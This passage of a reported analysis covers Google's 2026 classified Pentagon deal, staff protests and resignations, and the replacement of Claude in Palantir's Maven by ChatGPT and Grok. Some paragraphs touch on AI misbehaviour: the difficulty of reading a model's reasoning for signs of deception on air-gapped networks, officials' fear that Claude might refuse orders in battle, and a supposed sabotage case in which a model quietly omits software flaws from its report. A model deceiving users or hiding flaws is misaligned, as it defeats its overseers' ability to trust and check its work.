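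### Office agents and secret networks

Google runs the unclassified agents in its own cloud, so it can deal with faults as they arise. Most of their output is office paperwork, and someone usually has time to find mistakes.

The employees who wrote to Pichai in April pointed out that Google cannot monitor what people do with Gemini on classified systems, because those systems are "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks). According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, this makes "trust us" the only guardrail.

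Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting "only" API access. Over the internet, API requests go to the provider, which can scan them for abuse. Turner thinks the managers' reassurance is misleading for classified work. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure military data centre and that nothing travels back to the company. He has not seen the installation, but his guess is a good one because networks for secret data have to be isolated from the commercial cloud.

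Turner also worries about whether anyone will be able to check the model for signs that it is deceiving its users. Developers do this by reading the reasoning that advanced models write out before they answer, a method Google discusses in its own safety framework. On a classified network, only people with security clearances could read that text, and Turner doubts that the military will have anyone trained to do so by default. OpenAI has promised cleared engineers and safety researchers for its classified work, but the reported terms of Google's deal include nothing similar.

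The likely tasks are also more serious, such as assessing intelligence or planning strikes. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Gemini is still too slow and too large to run on a drone. The researcher was more concerned about precedent, because companies will find it hard to tighten these terms once they have better models to sell.

The distinction between classified and unclassified networks matters less for surveillance, though. Location records that the government buys from a data broker are not classified, so an analyst could in principle examine them with a model on an unclassified network. Refusing classified work would not have prevented that use. If Google did accept "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, the problem existed before April.

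### Google's and the Pentagon's reasons

Google told the press it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Hassabis told staff that Google needs to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail.

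Turner accepts for the sake of argument that the United States needs advanced military AI, but replies that Google could still supply it for some uses and withhold it for others. This is a reasonable answer to Hassabis, but it conflicts with the Pentagon's policy of putting an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. By Turner's count, Hegseth's deadline for adding the clause was 8 July. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he proposed, and thinks Google should then have walked away.

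If Google had refused the language, it might have lost the portal as well as the classified work, because the deadline applied to existing contracts too. Its managers had also seen the government designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Nolan, Google can argue that refusing would carry significant legal and business risks, and that several competitors had already agreed to the language. The second argument is more convincing as an explanation of the decision than as a justification, because each company that signs makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

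Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. After the break with Anthropic, that is a strong reason to add Gemini to the classified networks. It doesn't explain why Google had to give up control of its filters when OpenAI says it kept control of its own.

### Staff letters and management's answers

Google's employees had been organising since February. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The Decoder reports more than 900 signatories from Google alone, but that figure probably includes both companies.

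Turner instead focused on Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could manage without a hundred ordinary engineers but not without Dean. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's private petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that would allow missile defence but forbid targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days.

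When they met for lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading that body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but as far as Turner knows they never did. Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. This is only Turner's account, and he cannot know what Dean or Hassabis said in private, but the reported contract suggests that neither won a binding limit.

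On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Bloomberg Law's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Bloomberg published that story shortly after noon in Washington. If the reported signing time is also Washington time, Google signed the deal less than four hours later.

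The signatories reasoned that Google could not rule out harmful uses it could not see. That is logical, but they were asking for much more than Anthropic, which had supported classified work for more than a year and wanted to continue. Refusing all classified work would also have kept Gemini from harmless jobs, such as translating secret documents. Turner signed, although he thought a complete refusal was the wrong place to draw the line.

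A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures within a week. Management said in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so. The researcher complained that an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships had not acknowledged the agreement, and that some employees still didn't know about it.

In early May some of Google DeepMind's London staff asked the company to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people. They wanted Google to:

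- stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI;
- restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- set up an independent ethics body;
- let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at the laboratory backed the bid to unionize, though the staff as a whole had not voted. Google declined the request later that month and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's employment conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

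### Resignations and results

Several employees left over the agreement. Turner resigned after the signing. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his departure in June and wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, attributes his decision to the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she also objected to Google's work for Israel, and had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the April announcement.

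Dean's departure in August was a bigger loss, but it is unclear whether he left in protest. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that he left to start a company with three colleagues. Turner praised him for keeping his pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked his decision to the Pentagon.

None of this appears to have changed the agreement. The employees' clearest effect came before the signing, when the court brief made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. The drone withdrawal also came before the deal, and the reports attribute it to the ethics review. In November, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credited Liguori with helping to force a later concession that concerned the objectors themselves, a U-turn on gagging former staff.

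Employees had more power in 2018, when about four times as many signed the Maven petition and they asked Google to let one contract expire. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry have also made staff easier to ignore. The April letter's organisers said they would carry on until Google drew "clear, enforceable lines", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

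## How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Google was the third of Anthropic's rivals to agree to classified work, after xAI and OpenAI. By September 2026, ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude in Maven, the military's main software for intelligence and targeting. By early October, the Pentagon was saying it no longer used any Anthropic products. Claude had never been on GenAI.mil, so the Pentagon did not need to replace it there.

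### Agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon had found an alternative to Claude before it broke with Anthropic. By 23 February xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems, on the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic was refusing, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on 24 February, although it was unclear whether Grok could do all of Claude's work.

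The dispute also sped up the Pentagon's negotiations with other AI labs. On 19 February Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described them as "now more urgent" because the Pentagon might have to replace Claude. A few days later the New York Times reported that Google was "close" to a classified deal and OpenAI was "not close". But OpenAI signed that same week, while Google took another two months.

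On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the terms only as "lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and the semi-official "Impact Level 7".

Not all eight companies were supplying a replacement for Claude. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Amazon's cloud had hosted Claude. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some companies were on contract while others were still settling the details of their agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA,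 had not publicly released any model by July.

| Company | Agreement | Public evidence of classified use |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Signed by 23 February | Grok was in Maven by September |
| OpenAI | 27 February | Michael called it "already deployed" in March, and ChatGPT was in Maven by September |
| Google | 27 April | Selected users were testing Google's models by May, but operational use is unclear |
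| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Announced 1 May | Amazon's cloud hosted Claude before the dispute, but new use is unclear |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | Announced 1 May | None apparent |

The contracts remain mostly secret. On 6 July, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She also asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's February wording still applied. She requested answers by 20 July, but none appears to be public. Her letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard. If that is right, some officials still wanted the company back two months after the Pentagon had called it an unacceptable threat.

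### How soon the replacements were working

In March, Michael told a defence conference that the Pentagon had "already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks" and expected "minimal" disruption, Perez reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. The Washington Examiner also reported, in *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), that the military was using OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools before the May announcement.

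In March, "deployed" may have meant only that a model was on the network for testing, not that the military was using it to fight a war. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story from late May, describes a trial that began three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon chose 25 people who already used its AI tools heavily, from five theatre commands (headquarters that each cover a part of the world). They tried rival models, including OpenAI's and Google's, on a platform separate from Maven.

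In the trial, models responded differently to the same prompt, and users got better results by adapting the prompt to each model. A senior official said some participants had expected to prefer Claude but resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. The official would not release any scores. The trial had 25 users, perhaps five in each command, which was enough to reveal obvious problems but too few to rank the models for every kind of military work.

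### What it took to remove Claude from Maven

Claude was one component of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources and helps staff analyse intelligence, find targets and plan operations. All US combatant commands use the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists generative AI as a separate function from target management and from computer vision, which detects objects in images.

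Changing the model itself is quick, but rebuilding what people have made with it takes longer. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), however, Maven contained many prompts and workflows that Palantir had built with Claude, and the company would have to rebuild parts of its software.

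Suppose an intelligence officer uses Claude every morning to condense overnight reports about a port into one page, and another program maps the locations on that page. Claude's replacement writes a good summary but gives the coordinates in a different format. The officer notices at once if the mapping program rejects them, but if it misreads them, a ship appears in the wrong place and it may be some time before anyone notices. Someone therefore has to retest the whole chain, even if the new model is better than Claude.

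New software also needs security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that changing software at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that installing Microsoft Office takes months. Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the time from a first public call for proposals to permission to operate on a network "could be 18 months". The companies replacing Claude could skip some of that process because they already had Pentagon contracts. Stanley also said that newer procurement methods had cut the time needed to choose a supplier from months to days, which helps explain why agreements appeared so much faster than working systems.

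Users then have to learn where the new model makes mistakes. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and expected the risk to rise slightly during the change. The most experienced Claude users have the most to relearn, because they will keep checking the places where Claude goes wrong while the new model makes errors elsewhere.

### How long the removal took

On 20 March Colonel Arlon Smith told the defence publication Janes that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Other parts of the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven in late May, according to The Star.

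*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that the Maven part had moved "months ago". If "months" means at least two, Maven switched between late May and early July, three to four months after the removal order. That is fast by Pentagon standards, and it supports the Palantir source's optimism more than Kahn's pessimism.

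The original 180-day period ended at the start of September, when roughly a tenth of the classified work still depended on Claude, if Michael's figure is right. He expected to finish by the end of the month. In a statement the BBC reported on 5 October, the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. The removal therefore took about seven months from Trump's order. No outside body appears to have checked the Pentagon's claim.

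Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster". He may be right, but he led the break with Anthropic, so he is a poor judge of whether it went well. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the Pentagon had little reason to approve new versions of Claude after February, so users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude.

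### Claude in the war with Iran

The war began on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the exclusion. Claude was still part of Maven, but both men had allowed up to six months for the change, so using it during the war did not break their orders.

US forces used Maven in the war, and Maven included Claude, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported in March. According to Defense One, Maven helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession in the first days of the war.

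That does not establish that Claude chose any of them. Stanley's example of Maven's speed is satellite images that now reach commanders within minutes with possible targets already marked, and marking them is a job for computer vision, not a language model. Kahn described Claude as closer to a chatbot that summarised information and had no connection to weapons. The full extent of Claude's use in targeting is not public. A summary can still influence a strike, because a commander may approve a target based on a report that leaves something out.

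The gravest allegation concerns the attack on the primary school in Minab. Amnesty International counted 120 children among the dead and called it an unlawful US strike. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. Neither group's position depends on whether AI was involved, and no public evidence shows that Claude was. In May the senior official in The Star declined to say whether AI had played any part, citing an ongoing investigation.

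Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know either, which is believable because the company cannot see Pentagon users' prompts. For the same reason, he could not rule it out, though he said that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the system, so they are much better placed to answer the question.

### Exemptions and the Mythos discussions

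The blog Live in the Future mentions a March memorandum with possible exemptions from the removal order for mission-critical systems. Exemptions would make sense during a war, but the blog is weak evidence, and no exemption granted by the Pentagon appears to be public.

The Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The most important possible exception within the department is the National Security Agency, which reportedly used Mythos in the spring. It is unclear whether the agency still used the model in October, or whether the Pentagon's statement covered the agency.

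Before Anthropic made Mythos available outside the company in April, it briefed senior officials across several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. News outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that the government was still discussing collaboration "in an array of sensitive contexts".

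Differences within the administration explain part of the apparent contradiction. Civilian agencies were free to deal with Anthropic after the March injunction, but the Pentagon's designation survived, and the Pentagon took a harder line. In May Michael said that negotiations were on hold because of Anthropic's lawsuit and that rivals would match Mythos within a month or two. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion in September despite remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

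The National Security Agency's reported use is harder to explain if officials feared sabotage. A hostile supplier whose model inspected critical software could leave the flaws most useful to attackers out of its report, and nobody would know to look for them. The use is easier to explain if officials feared only that Claude might refuse an order in battle. A tool for finding software flaws is arguably safer in that respect than a model in a targeting system, because engineers can check each flaw before they fix anything, and a refusal would delay them rather than endanger troops. The court therefore had good reason to treat the Mythos talks as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

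### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

The dispute over usage terms ended the plan to add Claude to GenAI.mil. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but their models were not available there until 31 August, nearly nine months after Gemini.

The Pentagon had announced ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February. In June, OpenAI promised it for "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived almost two months after that. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes part of the wait to months of security testing.

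Michael said OpenAI was running on the military's networks in March, so its models apparently reached secret systems five months before they reached the unclassified portal. This is most likely because giving a few analysts access to a model through existing software takes less preparation than launching a complete product with file storage, projects and accounts for up to three million people.

ChatGPT Mil, the portal's version of ChatGPT, offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. It launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, and a source at OpenAI said the newer 5.6 would follow soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Grok for Government has faster and slower reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" that store how a team does a task. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, as Gemini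 is. Their custom assistants and playbooks compete to some extent with the agents Google introduced in March.

Adding more models may not fix what frustrates the portal's keenest users. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents. Staff had in fact been building agents with Google's tool for six months, so the official probably meant agents that can act in other programs. Connecting Gemini to the inbox would help that official more than adding a second or third chatbot.

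### Whether the dispute caused Google's March launch

If Google introduced its agents because of the dispute, there would probably be signs that it prepared them hurriedly after the break, that they took over Claude's work, or that officials presented them as a substitute.

The preparation almost certainly began before Trump's order, which came only eleven days before the launch. OpenAI needed nearly seven months to get from an announcement to a working product on the same portal. Google's task was easier because it was adding a feature to a product that the Pentagon had already approved, but eleven days is still very little time to adapt, test and clear a tool for three million people. The Pentagon had also hired Google to work on AI agents in July 2025 and was promoting agent tools when the portal opened in December.

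In December 2025, officials were still telling reporters that Claude was coming to the portal. They had also invited all four AI developers to supply models before the talks with Anthropic failed. This suggests that the Pentagon did not turn to Google as soon as Anthropic objected to its terms, even if the dispute began that autumn.

Google's agents did not take over Claude's work. They wrote memos and checked budgets, while Claude helped analysts in Maven with secret material that the agents' portal was not cleared to hold.

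Officials' statements are less conclusive. On launch day, Michael said the Pentagon was starting with unclassified networks because most users were there, which fits a plan for office work. But he also wanted Google's models on classified networks, where they would compete for Claude's old role. Journalists also linked the two stories. The short article *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported an update to the unclassified portal in April and ended with a pointer to a story about replacing Anthropic.

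The dispute may still have affected the date of the announcement, though there is no direct evidence that it did. A company or press office can easily move an announcement by a few days, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in showing that other suppliers wanted to work with it. Google's classified agreement in April is much more likely to have been a response to the dispute, because the Pentagon sped up those talks in February to prepare for losing Claude.

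### One supplier or several

Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month and the military could have been stuck with one that fell behind. He is right, and the Pentagon would have had good reason to add suppliers even if Anthropic had signed.

Yet the Pentagon repeated the mistake on GenAI.mil, relying on Google alone for the portal while warning about its dependence on Anthropic for classified work. Losing Gemini would have done less harm, because it would have delayed memos rather than air defence warnings. But Google could have raised its price or changed its product during that time, and the portal's users would have had no alternative there.

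By September the Pentagon had at least two models working in Maven and three on GenAI.mil. Most staff may still use Gemini, because it had a long head start and people tend to stay with the tool they know. The Pentagon does not appear to have published usage figures for each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT and Grok have become real alternatives.

Excluding Anthropic also conflicts with Michael's reasoning. If the best model changes every month, the military benefits from being able to use whichever company is ahead, and it has ruled out one of the strongest. He would answer that a supplier that restricts lawful uses is not dependable. That is a reason to avoid relying on Claude alone, but a weaker reason to refuse to use it alongside other models, since the military could switch to another whenever Claude's terms prohibited a task.

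The Pentagon has become more dependent on Palantir. In March it reportedly decided to make Maven a "program of record", which helps the system spread across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Stanley says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgets. A break with Palantir would be harder to manage than the one with Anthropic because the military would have to replace the whole platform, not just a model inside it.
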